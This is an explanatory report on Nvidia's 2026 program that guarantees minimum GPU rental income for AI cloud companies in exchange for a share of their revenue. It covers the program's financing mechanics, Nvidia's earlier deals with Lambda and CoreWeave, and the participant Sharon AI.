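# Nvidia's July 2026 revenue-sharing and credit-support program for AI clouds

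## How AI clouds pay for GPUs, and Nvidia's earlier guarantees

On July 1, 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run AI models, introduced an optional program for firms that buy those chips and rent them out. Nvidia promises each participating firm a minimum income from the chips, so that lenders will finance the purchase, and takes a share of any income above that minimum. Nvidia presented the program as a way to get computing power to startups that cannot finance it themselves. Critics object that Nvidia is propping up demand for its own products and gaining power over its customers.

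### What an AI cloud sells

An AI cloud, which the industry also calls a neocloud, buys graphics processing units (GPUs) by the thousand, installs them in a data center with networking, storage and cooling, and rents out the computing power. It sells that power by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. Prices depend on the age of the chip and on how long the customer commits. According to Nvidia, a one-year rental of the H100, a chip from 2022, cost about $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and about $2.35 in March 2026, and the newer B200 rented for roughly $5.30 to $7.05. At $2.35, an H100 rented for every hour of the year brings in about $20,600. The cloud earns nothing for hours when the chip is not rented, and it cannot sell those hours later.

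The best-known AI cloud is CoreWeave, a New Jersey company. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, it took in $5.1 billion and lost $1.2 billion that year, and ran 43 data centers at the end of the year. Some of its customers pay as they go, but most sign multi-year take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave's contracts averaged about five years. Capacity contracted this way is called offtake, and the customer is called the offtaker.

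Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs, but these very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, differ from AI clouds mainly in where their money comes from. Until recently, they paid for most of their AI construction with cash from their other businesses, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (2026), by Nishball, Cheang and Fong of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Oracle, Meta and Google have since begun to borrow for it too, but a company like Meta borrows on the strength of its whole business, and an AI cloud has no other business to support its borrowing. An AI cloud may have a hyperscaler as a customer, though, since Meta and Microsoft rent capacity from AI clouds in addition to building their own.

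The sums are large for a young company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000, ThePrint reported. At that price, 10,000 of them cost $300 million to $400 million, before networking, storage or a building. In 2025 CoreWeave announced plans to commit up to $6 billion, more than its revenue for that year, to equip a single data center in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. The site would start with 100 megawatts of power and could expand to 300.

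### Borrowing against chips and contracts

AI clouds pay for a cluster with a mix of equity and debt. The owners put in the equity, which they can lose, and use it to pay the deposits on the hardware. Nishball and colleagues put the usual loan at 70 to 80% of the value of the GPUs. AI clouds also issue bonds and shares, lease equipment and take credit from manufacturers, but their characteristic form of financing is a loan secured by both the chips and a customer's contract to rent them.

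CoreWeave helped to establish this kind of GPU-backed debt. It raised $2.3 billion in August 2023, according to its law firm, Kirkland & Ellis (2024), and by March 2026 it could borrow $8.5 billion in a single loan. The borrower in the 2026 loan is a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, and the lenders have a claim on nearly everything it owns. The loan is non-recourse, so if the subsidiary fails to pay, the lenders can seize its assets but cannot pursue the parent company for the shortfall. CoreWeave called it the first GPU-backed loan to earn an investment-grade rating, which means that rating agencies consider default unlikely. The agencies had more than the chips to assess, because contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion also backed the debt, as Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported.

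The contract matters so much because banks size a loan by the cash they expect the cluster to generate. They divide the cash for each period by the interest and principal due in that period, and call the result the debt service coverage ratio. A ratio of 1.3 means $130 of cash for every $100 owed. To calculate it, a bank needs a revenue figure. A five-year take-or-pay contract with a strong customer provides one. Without such a contract, the bank has to guess what a GPU-hour will sell for in 2029 or 2030, after Nvidia has released several newer chips.

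Banks have little to base that guess on. AI clouds and their customers usually negotiate rental prices in private, and there is no active futures market where a lender could see expected prices or hedge against a fall. There is also no long record of GPUs' residual value, meaning what they are worth after four or five years of heavy use. The H100 rental price rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, which benefited H100 owners but did not suggest a stable market. When a hyperscaler such as Meta signs the contract, the lender can skip most of this analysis. The remaining risks are that Meta will not pay, which is unlikely, and that the AI cloud will fail to build and run the cluster properly.

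When CoreWeave borrowed against the Meta contracts, it paid about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of the loan, just under one percentage point more than Meta paid on its own five-year bonds. CoreWeave's unsecured five-year bonds, where investors rely on CoreWeave alone, yielded about 10%. For a $1 billion cluster with $750 million of debt, four extra percentage points would add $30 million in interest in the first year. In a model by Nishball and colleagues, raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cut the pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. They expect a smaller cloud with a shorter record to pay more than 10%.

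A cloud that wants to serve startups cannot offer lenders the contract they ask for. Venture-funded startups want a large cluster for a short time, to reach their next funding round and then rent again. Inference providers, which run trained AI models for other businesses, refuse to commit for more than a year and would rather go without the GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis. Many of these customers have the cash to pay, but they lack a credit rating and are unwilling to commit to five years of payments. A cloud with fifty such customers might therefore rent out all its GPUs and still have only a year of contracted income to set against a five-year loan.

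New clouds also have trouble getting started because each party they need wants to see others commit first. Lenders want a customer contract. The customer wants proof that the cloud can pay the deposits on its hardware. Those deposits require equity, but equity investors want the customer and lenders in place. The data center owner wants the customer, equity and loans in place before renting out space. Clouds do get past this, often because a private equity firm brings the parties together. In mid-2026, a GPU shortage also let some clouds demand that startups on short-term contracts prepay as much as the full contract value, so the startups in effect financed the cluster.

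SemiAnalysis sells rental-price data and advice to lenders in this market, so it has a commercial reason to stress how poorly equipped they are. Its claim that the appetite to lend "drops off almost entirely" outside five-year contracts with hyperscaler backing is also a little too strong, given later events. In August 2026 CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years on customer contracts that average about three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). The lenders accepted that repayment would depend for roughly two years on what the market then pays for older GPUs. But CoreWeave is the easiest case because it had $104 billion of contracted business by that month (Fortune, 2026) and years of repayments behind it, and clouds with neither have a harder time borrowing.

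Such a cloud can seek credit support, a promise from a strong company that makes lenders willing to lend to a weaker one. The strong company doesn't have to want the GPUs for itself. Google, which designs its own AI chips, has guaranteed the rent of data centers that buy those chips to serve the AI developer Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips*. Nvidia has a credit rating of AA, near the top of the scale, and benefits when more companies can buy GPUs.

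### The Lambda and CoreWeave deals of 2025

Nvidia had made commitments to AI clouds before the program existed. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to rent GPUs from Lambda, a smaller AI cloud that it had invested in and that uses only Nvidia's chips. The Information reported two contracts, one for 10,000 GPUs at $1.3 billion over four years and one for 8,000 more at $200 million over an unspecified period. The trade press article *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave's unused cloud capacity* (Tomás, 2025) gives five years for the whole deal. Over four years, the larger contract comes to about $3.70 per GPU-hour. The two contracts made Nvidia the biggest customer of Lambda, which was preparing to go public.

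The Lambda deal was a rental, in which Nvidia owes the rent and gets the use of the machines. Nvidia's own researchers have used them, according to a later report by The Information quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter on the AI industry. The deal gave Lambda four years of income from a customer with excellent credit, which is what lenders look for. In August 2026, Lambda closed a $926 million loan with an investment-grade rating, secured on GPU servers and the income from them and scheduled to be fully repaid by the end of 2030 (Lambda, 2026). Lambda described the customer only as "an investment-grade offtaker," but a source told Bloomberg it was Nvidia, according to The Next Web. If the source is right, Lambda borrowed to buy Nvidia's chips on the strength of Nvidia's promise to rent them.

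The CoreWeave deal of September 2025 has a different structure. CoreWeave disclosed in a securities filing that Nvidia, already a shareholder, had placed an order worth $6.3 billion under an April 2023 agreement. If CoreWeave's customers do not fill its data centers, Nvidia is "obligated to purchase the residual unsold capacity" through April 13, 2032, provided that CoreWeave delivers the service as agreed. The companies did not disclose how much computing power the order covers. Spread evenly over the term, $6.3 billion is a little under $1 billion a year, about a fifth of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue.

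The filing reads as though Nvidia had guaranteed all the capacity CoreWeave might fail to sell, but CoreWeave's executives described a narrower arrangement to investors two months later. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal said that CoreWeave may interrupt and resell capacity reserved for Nvidia, and that whatever it does not resell "will remain committed to NVIDIA." He said the intended buyers were smaller customers, such as fast-growing AI labs, that want shorter terms and lower upfront payments. Chief executive Michael Intrator called the contract a disciplined way to finance computing power for parts of the market that CoreWeave had been unable to reach.

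If a cloud rents 1,000 GPUs to Nvidia under an ordinary contract like Lambda's, Nvidia pays for all of them for the whole term, and startups can use them only if Nvidia gives them up. Under a contract like CoreWeave's, the cloud looks for other tenants first, and Nvidia pays for the GPUs left over. If startups rent 800 of 1,000, Nvidia pays for 200, and if they all leave when their one-year terms end, it pays for all 1,000. Both contracts give the cloud a minimum income that it and its lenders can count on. But a rental is a known expense that gives Nvidia computing power it may well need, while a promise to buy unsold capacity is more like insurance against a weak rental market. The promise can cost Nvidia nothing for years and then a lot at once, for computing power that nobody else wanted at the price.

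The insurance also complicates CoreWeave's accounts. The company's remaining performance obligations, the standard measure of revenue under signed contracts, exclude the part of the Nvidia order that it expects to resell, as accounting rules require. CoreWeave includes the order in its "revenue backlog," a looser measure of its own, which stood at $55.6 billion in September 2025. Nvidia would owe up to a ninth of that backlog only if CoreWeave couldn't sell the capacity to other customers.

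Investors still valued the protection, and CoreWeave's shares rose nearly 30% in the week after the announcement, according to The Information. Neither company described the arrangement as a product available to other clouds, and the public terms gave Nvidia no share of the rent CoreWeave collected from other customers.

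## What Nvidia offers and what it takes in return

The July 2026 program keeps the main feature of the CoreWeave order, Nvidia's promise to pay for computing power that a cloud fails to sell, but a cloud that accepts the promise now gives Nvidia part of its rental income in return. Participation is optional, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue*, so a cloud that can finance its GPUs another way can still buy them outright and keep all the rent.

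In a July 1 announcement co-written by its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, Nvidia argued that young AI companies had little access to expensive infrastructure because even their long-term commitments did not secure financing. It cited Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which run or train AI models for other businesses, as companies that need capacity immediately but also need room to change their plans as their products grow. Under the new model, AI clouds would buy Nvidia's hardware to serve such customers, and Nvidia would earn its usual revenue from the sale plus "a share of the cloud revenue on the supported capacity."

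The announcement contained no percentages, minimum amounts, or explanation of what the "credit support" would consist of. Kress gave a fuller account eight weeks later, when she presented Nvidia's quarterly results to investors.

### From the guarantee to the revenue share

A deal starts with a cloud that has a planned facility and many interested customers but lacks the single long-term contract that lenders typically want. Nvidia instead makes a take-or-pay commitment on part of the capacity, Kress said on August 26, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She called it "a minimum revenue guarantee that gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project." A bank can include this guaranteed amount, the revenue floor, in its calculations for years in which the cloud has no other signed contracts, much as CoreWeave's lenders could with Meta's contracts.

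The cloud then raises the money from others, and Nvidia advances no cash. "We're not making loans," Kress said, adding that independent investors still judge every deal on its merits. But lenders will consider Nvidia's promise among those merits, and a bank that would have refused the loan without it is lending partly on Nvidia's credit.

Nvidia's commitment takes effect only after the cloud has obtained its other financing, according to DoNews' *英伟达：与新云协议相关的承诺总额为320亿美元*, a Chinese news brief on Nvidia's November earnings call. The commitment is also supposed to help the cloud obtain that financing, so each seems to depend on the other. Parties to large construction loans usually handle this with conditional contracts. The bank would agree to lend if Nvidia's commitment is in place, Nvidia would agree to be bound if the bank lends, and both promises would become binding together. The condition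 also protects Nvidia from owing money to a cloud that never raised enough to build.

The cloud buys the GPUs with the loan and its owners' equity, and Nvidia makes an ordinary hardware sale. Once the facility is running, the cloud rents out the GPUs and Nvidia takes a share of the revenue above the floor. "We get paid twice," Kress said, adding that the second payment could bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term.

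Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, published with the August results, adds that the company would receive its share only "if certain criteria are met" and that the share would come from what the clouds earn from "third-party customers." Under that wording, any rent that Nvidia pays would not count toward the shared revenue. The criteria could be as simple as revenue passing the floor, but they could also include a minimum level of use or restrictions on which customers may rent the capacity.

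Nvidia's announcement and Kress's account both describe Nvidia taking a share of what the cloud earns. A startup that rents GPUs from a participating cloud pays the cloud's price and owes Nvidia nothing directly. Early coverage in Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, instead said that AI developers would receive credits for tokens, the small units of text in which AI services measure usage, in exchange for a share of the developers' future sales. Neither the announcement nor Kress's account describes such a trade. Nvidia may have a separate arrangement with developers, but the rest of this account follows Nvidia's description.

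### An invented example

No participant has published full terms, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate how the parts fit together. They are not estimates of any real deal.

Suppose a cloud buys 10,000 GPUs, which gives it 87.6 million GPU-hours to sell in a year. It rents out 90% of them at $3 each and takes in about $236.5 million. Nvidia has guaranteed half the capacity, 5,000 GPUs, at $2.50 an hour year-round, which sets a revenue floor of $109.5 million. The cloud's revenue exceeds that floor by about $127 million. If Nvidia's share is 20% of the excess, Nvidia receives about $25.4 million and the cloud keeps $211.1 million, from which it pays its lenders and running costs.

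In a year like this, the guarantee costs Nvidia nothing, and the cloud gives up nearly 11% of its revenue for protection it did not use. Whether that is expensive depends on the cloud's alternatives. If it could otherwise have borrowed only at a much higher rate, the interest it saves could cover a good part of the $25.4 million. If it could not have borrowed at all, it is sharing income from a business it would not have had.

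The revenue share is worth much less to Nvidia than the hardware sale. At Huang's 2024 price for the B200, 10,000 GPUs sell for $300 million to $400 million. A share of $25.4 million a year comes to about $152 million over six years, the length of the agreement that Sharon AI, one of the first two participants, disclosed. That income would also arrive gradually and, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, would shrink if the clouds could not keep their machines rented. To earn $1 billion a year on the example's terms, Nvidia would need about 394,000 GPUs in the program. The first two participants have announced plans for up to 210,000 between them. The revenue share could therefore bring in "billions" if the program grows or if Nvidia's real share is larger than 20%, but the hardware sale is likely to remain the main reward.

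The result also depends heavily on which revenue Nvidia shares in, which the company has described in two ways. The example applies the 20% to the whole facility's revenue above the floor, which is the natural reading of what Kress said in August. In July, Nvidia wrote that it would share in revenue "on the supported capacity." If that means only the 5,000 guaranteed GPUs, Nvidia receives much less. Those GPUs earn about $118.3 million at $3 an hour and 90% use, which is $8.8 million above the floor, so Nvidia's 20% comes to less than $1.8 million. Nvidia would receive fourteen times as much if its share applied to the whole facility. The gap narrows if "supported capacity" means everything that the cloud could finance with Nvidia's help, which may well be what Nvidia meant.

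### Top-up or rental

Kress described the floor in two ways in one sentence, and they don't quite mean the same thing. A "minimum revenue guarantee" suggests that Nvidia pays only the difference if the cloud's revenue falls short. A "take-or-pay commitment on a portion of the facility's capacity" suggests a rental, in which Nvidia pays for 5,000 GPUs every year and can use them, as with Lambda.

The table applies both versions to the invented cloud in a good year and a bad one. In the rental version, the percentage of hours rented refers to the 5,000 GPUs that Nvidia has not taken. Amounts are in millions of dollars per year.

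| | Top-up, 90% rented | Top-up, 30% rented | Rental, 90% rented | Rental, 30% rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers pay the cloud | 236.5 | 78.8 | 118.3 | 39.4 |
| Nvidia pays the cloud | 0 | 30.7 | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| The cloud pays Nvidia its share | 25.4 | 0 | 23.7 | 7.9 |
| The cloud keeps | 211.1 | 109.5 | 204.1 | 141.0 |

In good years, a rental and a top-up are worth about the same to the cloud. In those years, Nvidia pays $109.5 million for a rental and gets the use of 5,000 GPUs, whereas with a top-up it pays nothing and gets no GPUs. In bad years, the rental is worth more to the cloud because Nvidia's payment comes on top of whatever other customers pay.

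The distinction matters even more to a lender. Suppose the cluster costs $500 million and the cloud borrows $375 million of that at 8%, to be repaid in five equal annual payments of about $93.9 million. If power, space and staff cost another $30 million a year, the cloud needs to keep about $123.9 million of revenue each year to pay its bills. Without help from Nvidia, it reaches that amount by renting out 47% of its hours at $3. With a top-up, it needs to rent out about 49%, because Nvidia takes a share of revenue above the floor. With a rental, it needs to fill only about 14% of the hours on the remaining 5,000 GPUs.

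A top-up on these terms thus limits the damage from a missed payment but does not make one less likely. With no other customers at all, the cloud would still receive $109.5 million and, after running costs, could pay about 85% of what it owed that year. A bank may value that highly, since it can plan for a 15% shortfall more easily than for a total loss. Nvidia could also guarantee more of the facility, or guarantee it at a higher price, until the floor covered the loan payments completely. The size of the floor relative to the debt is therefore a better measure of a lender's safety than the mere existence of a guarantee.

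Nvidia's wording fits either version. Nvidia lists the cloud services it rents for its own research, such as designing chips and developing its open AI models, on a separate line that does not include the program's agreements. This suggests that it does not expect to use most of the capacity. Its stated aim also suggests this, because startups could not use GPUs that Nvidia occupied. However, under an ordinary take-or-pay contract, Nvidia would pay the full amount every year.

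Both descriptions could be accurate if the new contracts follow the CoreWeave order, in which Nvidia pays only for the reserved capacity that CoreWeave does not resell. Nvidia's payment would then also depend on which GPUs the contract counts as sold first. Suppose other customers rent 30% of the example cloud's hours. Nvidia pays $43.8 million for the remaining guaranteed hours if the contract counts those rentals toward the guaranteed half, or the full $109.5 million if it counts them toward the other half.

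### The commitments so far

Nvidia reports its promises under the program in a line called "AI cloud agreements," which totaled $36 billion on July 26, 2026. The table also shows the line for cloud services that Nvidia rents for its own use. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | AI cloud agreements | Cloud services for Nvidia's own use |
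|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | 0 | 3 |
| 2028 | 6 | 8 |
| 2029 | 8 | 7 |
| 2030 | 7 | 6 |
| 2031 | 6 | 4 |
| 2032 and later | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 29 |

The largest single-year figure, $8 billion, is about a twelfth of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the three months to July. The program is also fairly small compared with Nvidia's other commitments. In the August commentary, Nvidia listed about $530 billion of commitments and guarantees, more than half of it for supplies such as memory chips. The AI cloud agreements made up about 7% of the total.

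The schedule shows that Nvidia expected to owe nothing, or an amount that rounds to nothing, before fiscal 2028, which suggests that the facilities were still to be built or financed. A quarter of the total is scheduled for fiscal 2032 or later, when GPUs installed in 2027 would be about four years old or older. The yearly amount falls from $8 billion in fiscal 2029 to $6 billion in fiscal 2031, too large a drop to come from rounding. If every agreement guaranteed a constant sum for six years, the total would not fall that early. Either some agreements are much shorter than Sharon AI's, or the guaranteed amount declines as the chips age. A declining guarantee would make commercial sense, because older GPUs usually rent for less and the cloud owes less as it repays its debt.

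By the end of October the total had fallen to $32 billion, according to DoNews, which attributed the figure to Kress. DoNews gave no reason for the drop of $4 billion, or 11%, in three months. Payments by Nvidia probably don't explain it, because the July schedule had none due in that period. A cloud may have failed to raise its financing, reduced its plans or found a customer whose contract made Nvidia's help unnecessary. Nvidia may also have moved an agreement to another line of its accounts. Because the figure is a net total, Nvidia could have added new agreements while larger ones lapsed. Even a flat total would have been a modest result for a four-month-old program that was meant to expand, but the figure alone doesn't show whether interest fell or a single large project fell through.

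The financing condition affects both totals. If a cloud never raises the rest of its money, Nvidia owes it nothing, so some of the $32 billion may never become an obligation. Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), a summary of company filings prepared with AI, also describes the commitments in the November results as dependent on the cloud providers' financing, and on their getting the infrastructure running. Neither outlet reported how much of the total had met those conditions.

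Nvidia's August commentary also covers other support for customers that is separate from the AI cloud program. Nvidia had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data center rent for certain AI clouds. It had also signed $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to hand over to other companies. In August, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with an Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. These commitments help companies obtain buildings and electricity, whereas the program supports a cloud's income from renting out GPUs. A cloud could receive both kinds of support, in which case Nvidia's exposure to it would exceed that cloud's share of the $36 billion.

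### How the deals appear in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia said in the commentary that it will earn revenue "on the upfront sale" of the hardware. The sale adds to its results near the start of a deal. The revenue share would arrive gradually over the following years, and any payments under the floor would also mostly come later. A quarter in which several participating clouds take delivery will look strong whether or not those clouds later find enough customers.

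Kress described the floor as a guarantee, but Nvidia did not include it in its table of guarantees. That table gives the "maximum gross exposure," the most Nvidia could have to pay, which was $108.5 billion including the Ohio campus. Nvidia lists the $36 billion under "future commitments" and does not say whether it is a maximum or an expected cost. If the floor is a rental, the two are nearly the same, since Nvidia will pay the full amount. If it is a top-up, $36 billion is probably the maximum, and the actual cost could be close to zero in a strong market or much higher if demand or rental prices fall.

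The form of the floor may also affect how much revenue Nvidia can report from the original sale. Under US accounting rules, money that a seller pays to a customer normally reduces the seller's revenue from that customer, unless it pays for a separate product or service that is worth the price. If Nvidia rents GPUs that it needs at a market rate, the rent is an ordinary expense and the hardware revenue is unchanged. If Nvidia tops up a cloud's income and receives no computing power in return, the payment could arguably be treated as a partial refund on the chips. The same question arises if Nvidia rents GPUs above the market rate.

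Nvidia did not explain in the August commentary which treatment it uses, or whether it sets aside part of the sale price against floors it may have to pay. The choice would not change the company's overall results much, because the $36 billion is spread over more than five years and Nvidia's revenue was $96 billion in a single quarter. It would matter more to anyone judging whether the program makes money, because a sale that looks highly profitable at the start could turn out to include a large discount that Nvidia pays later.

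### Terms that remain undisclosed

Nvidia has disclosed who pays whom, but very few of the amounts. Tom's Hardware reported in July that neither Nvidia nor its partners had disclosed how they split the revenue. Kress did not give a percentage in August either, and the share could differ between clouds. The 20% in the example might be far too high or far too low.

The price per GPU-hour and the portion of each facility that Nvidia covers, which together set the floor, are also missing. Without the price, the $36 billion cannot be converted into a number of GPUs. It would pay for about 274,000 GPUs for six years at $2.50 an hour, but only half as many at $5 an hour, which is closer to what the newer B200 rented for in early 2026.

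Nvidia has not said what the "certain criteria" for its revenue share are, or whether it collects before or after the lenders. The loan calculation above assumes Nvidia collects first. If Nvidia instead took its share from what remained after the loan payment, the cloud would need to rent out fewer hours to make that payment, and banks would presumably find the arrangement more attractive.

Most of the participants are unknown. Nvidia described Sharon AI and Firmus in July as "among the first" to join, and in August it referred to agreements with "leading AI clouds" without listing them. It also did not break the $36 billion down by company, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia has spread its risk over many clouds or concentrated it in two or three.

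## The first two participants, Sharon AI and Firmus

Nvidia has not broken down its $36 billion of AI cloud agreements by company, but Sharon AI has disclosed that its contract is worth $4.9 billion over six years, about a seventh of the total. Firmus plans a campus with room for more than four times as many GPUs as Sharon AI's deal covers. In October 2026, however, it withdrew a share listing that could have raised up to $5.5 billion.

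### Sharon AI before the deal

Sharon AI is a small Australian AI cloud listed on Nasdaq as SharonAI Holdings. It keeps its GPUs in other companies' data centers in Australia and New Zealand and rents them out mostly on five-year take-or-pay contracts. Its main landlord is NextDC, an Australian data center operator. In November 2025 Sharon AI leased 50 megawatts at NextDC's M3 site in Melbourne, according to *Sharon AI signs 50MW lease agreement with NEXTDC in Melbourne, Australia* (Tan, 2025). Leasing spares the company the cost and delay of construction but makes it depend on its landlords for electricity. It also promotes its location to customers, because governments and regulated businesses in the region often want their data to stay there.

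Sharon AI had almost no revenue when it made its deal with Nvidia. It took in $1.57 million in 2025 and lost $39.6 million, according to Quartr's *SharonAI (SHAZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). The Nvidia contract is supposed to bring in an average of at least $817 million a year, about 520 times as much. Sharon AI had already been a certified Nvidia Cloud Partner since December 2024 and was one of only three in Australia, according to Miller's *Sharon AI Expands Its Strategic Collaboration with Nvidia* (2026).

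### What Nvidia promised Sharon AI

Sharon AI announced the six-year deal on June 12, 2026, almost three weeks before Nvidia made the program public. The deal covers 72 megawatts of new data center capacity in Australia and up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs, a recent version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Sharon AI said the new site brought its total capacity to 132 megawatts, "of which 102MW is now contracted to end customers." That wording is generous, because Sharon AI had only 60 megawatts outside the Nvidia deal, so the 102 must include at least 42 that Nvidia had guaranteed. The company most likely counted all 72 megawatts in the deal. Two months later, it was still looking for customers to use that capacity.

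James Manning, Sharon AI's co-founder and chief executive, said on the SharonAI (2026) earnings call of August 6 that some commentators had misunderstood the contract. He called Nvidia's guarantee of a minimum rental price "a floor, not a ceiling." When Sharon AI rents the GPUs to others for more than that minimum, it keeps the whole minimum and splits the rest with Nvidia.

This account helps show whether Nvidia's commitment is a top-up or a rental. Manning spoke of reselling the Nvidia capacity, much as CoreWeave's executives described their own order in 2025. The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) also describes Nvidia as guaranteeing to rent whatever a cloud cannot resell. Nvidia therefore apparently pays the minimum price only for GPUs that Sharon AI cannot rent to someone else.

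Manning's figures also imply a minimum price of about $2.33 per GPU-hour, which is $817 million a year divided by the 350.4 million GPU-hours that 40,000 GPUs provide running all year. This estimate assumes that the guarantee covers all 40,000 chips, as Manning implied. If it covered only half, the price would be twice as high.

The guaranteed $2.33 is low for such new chips. Shortly before the August call, Sharon AI signed a five-year, $373 million contract for 2,048 B300s, which belong to the same generation as the GB300. That customer will pay about $4.16 per GPU-hour. The guaranteed price is almost the same as the $2.35 that a one-year rental of an H100 cost in March 2026, when the H100 was a four-year-old design. Rental prices could therefore fall a long way before the guarantee costs Nvidia anything, provided that Sharon AI can find tenants. That margin will shrink as the chips age.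 By the last years of the contract, the GB300 will be as old as the H100 was in 2026, and nobody knows whether it will still rent so well. Manning gave the $817 million as an average, so the guaranteed price may start higher and decline, which would fit the falling yearly totals in Nvidia's accounts.

If a strong market let Sharon AI rent out all 40,000 GPUs around the clock at $4 an hour, the company would take in about $1.4 billion a year, some $585 million above the minimum. Every ten percentage points of revenue share would then bring Nvidia about $58 million a year. Manning pointed out that this gives Nvidia a reason to help Sharon AI find customers that pay well.

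On the August call, Manning said that reselling the Nvidia capacity was the short-term priority, ahead of selling 92 megawatts that Sharon AI had available elsewhere. Interested customers generally wanted contracts of three to five years, and some asked whether taking 5,000 of the 40,000 GPUs would secure them at least as many at the next site. If a customer signs for three years, Nvidia's guarantee still covers the same GPUs for the remaining three years. The guarantee would then protect a lender mainly after the customer's contract ends, when rental prices are hardest to predict.

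The $4.9 billion also depends on how much Sharon AI builds. Manning called it "minimum revenue," but the deal is for "up to" 40,000 GPUs, and Nvidia would presumably not pay for chips that Sharon AI never installs. If it stopped at 20,000 GPUs, the minimum would probably fall by about half.

### How Sharon AI raised its own money

Nvidia's promise did not pay for any hardware, so Sharon AI had to raise the money elsewhere. The table lists its main sources of funding, as reported by Quartr, Miller, Converge Digest's *Australia’s Sharon AI Signs NVIDIA Deal for 40,000 GB300 GPUs* and Webull. Convertible notes are loans that the holder can exchange for shares, and pre-funded warrants are rights to buy shares for which the buyer has already paid almost all of the price.

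| Date | Type of funding | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | Convertible notes | $103 million |
| January 2026 | GPU-backed loan from USD.AI | Up to $500 million |
| January 2026 | Revenue-share facility from Digital Alpha | Up to $200 million |
| February 2026 | Nasdaq listing | $125 million |
| Spring 2026 | Convertible notes at 6%, due 2031 | $350 million |
| June 2026 | Shares and pre-funded warrants | About $900 million |
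| June 2026 | Convertible notes at 4.75%, due 2032 | $700 million |

Sharon AI raised the June money through a private placement, a sale to selected investors rather than the public. Situational Awareness, an investment fund focused on AI, and funds managed by Oaktree Capital Management led the placement. Sharon AI said it would use the proceeds to support the Nvidia deal, which was already public when the placement closed.

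The loan from USD.AI, a blockchain-based lending platform, is non-recourse, like CoreWeave's, and secured by the GPUs. Sharon AI pays for Digital Alpha's facility with a share of revenue, as in Nvidia's program. Both arrangements predate the Nvidia deal by about five months, so Nvidia's guarantee cannot explain them.

Sharon AI also does not seem to have relied on either one by the summer. On the August call, Manning said the company had raised about $2.2 billion since December 2025, and the listing, the share sales and the convertible notes alone add up to that amount. The June 30 balance sheet that Sharon AI (2026) published the same day lists debt from the convertible notes and some small equipment leases, but it lists no GPU-backed loan.

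That is a little surprising, because Nvidia designed the program to persuade lenders. Manning said lenders view the guarantee very favorably, since they "can bank the guaranteed revenues in their models." But up to the end of June, the money came from investors who bought shares or notes convertible into shares. Such investors usually hope to profit from growth as well as to get their money back.

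This left existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. The number of Class A shares tripled in the first half of 2026, from 11.8 million to 35.7 million, not counting the shares that holders of the warrants and notes could still claim. The stock closed more than 10% lower on the day of the Nvidia announcement, according to Barchart, but rose over the quarter as a whole. That rise made the convertible notes more valuable, and Sharon AI had to record the increase as a loss of $400.4 million. This loss accounted for most of the company's $430.4 million net loss for the quarter but used no cash.

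Sharon AI had $1.86 billion in cash on June 30, up from $71 million six months earlier. At the price Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave for the B200 in 2024, 40,000 GPUs would cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion. GB300s may well cost more, and Sharon AI also has to buy networking and storage and fill orders from other customers. Manning described Sharon AI as "well funded" for its near-term construction, which seems fair. But the company will probably have to borrow against its contracts to finish everything it has announced.

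Customers are another source of funds. On the August call, Manning said that a customer typically pays part of its contract in advance, which lets Sharon AI order the hardware with less of its own money. By September 30, these deposits had reached about $0.8 billion. *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026), the Second Order website's analysis of the company's filings, reports that the deposits typically sit in escrow, where Sharon AI cannot spend them, until the customer accepts the finished cluster. A deposit shows a supplier or lender that the customer is serious, but Sharon AI still has to pay for the machines before it can use the money.

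### How much of Sharon AI's capacity is running

Between June and August, Sharon AI raised its secured capacity from 132 to 212 megawatts and its forecast of GPUs installed by mid-2027 from 55,000 to more than 64,000. The Nvidia deal accounts for up to 40,000 of those GPUs. On the August call, Manning said the company had handed one cluster of B300s over to a customer that month and expected the first substantial revenue in the fourth quarter.

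Actual revenue was $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.9 million in the third. Over the same period, the total value of the company's contracts reached about $9.6 billion. Sean attributes the gap mainly to the last step before billing, when the customer tests the cluster Sharon AI has installed and must accept it before payments start. On September 30 the company had $1.39 billion of construction in progress on its books, compared with $89 million of technology equipment, so most of its hardware spending had not yet produced revenue.

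In November, Sharon AI expected 30 of its 129 contracted megawatts to be earning revenue from January 2027. It targeted annualized revenue of $400 million to $450 million for that month, up from $50 million in September. Reaching the target depends on two large clusters passing their customers' tests in December and January.

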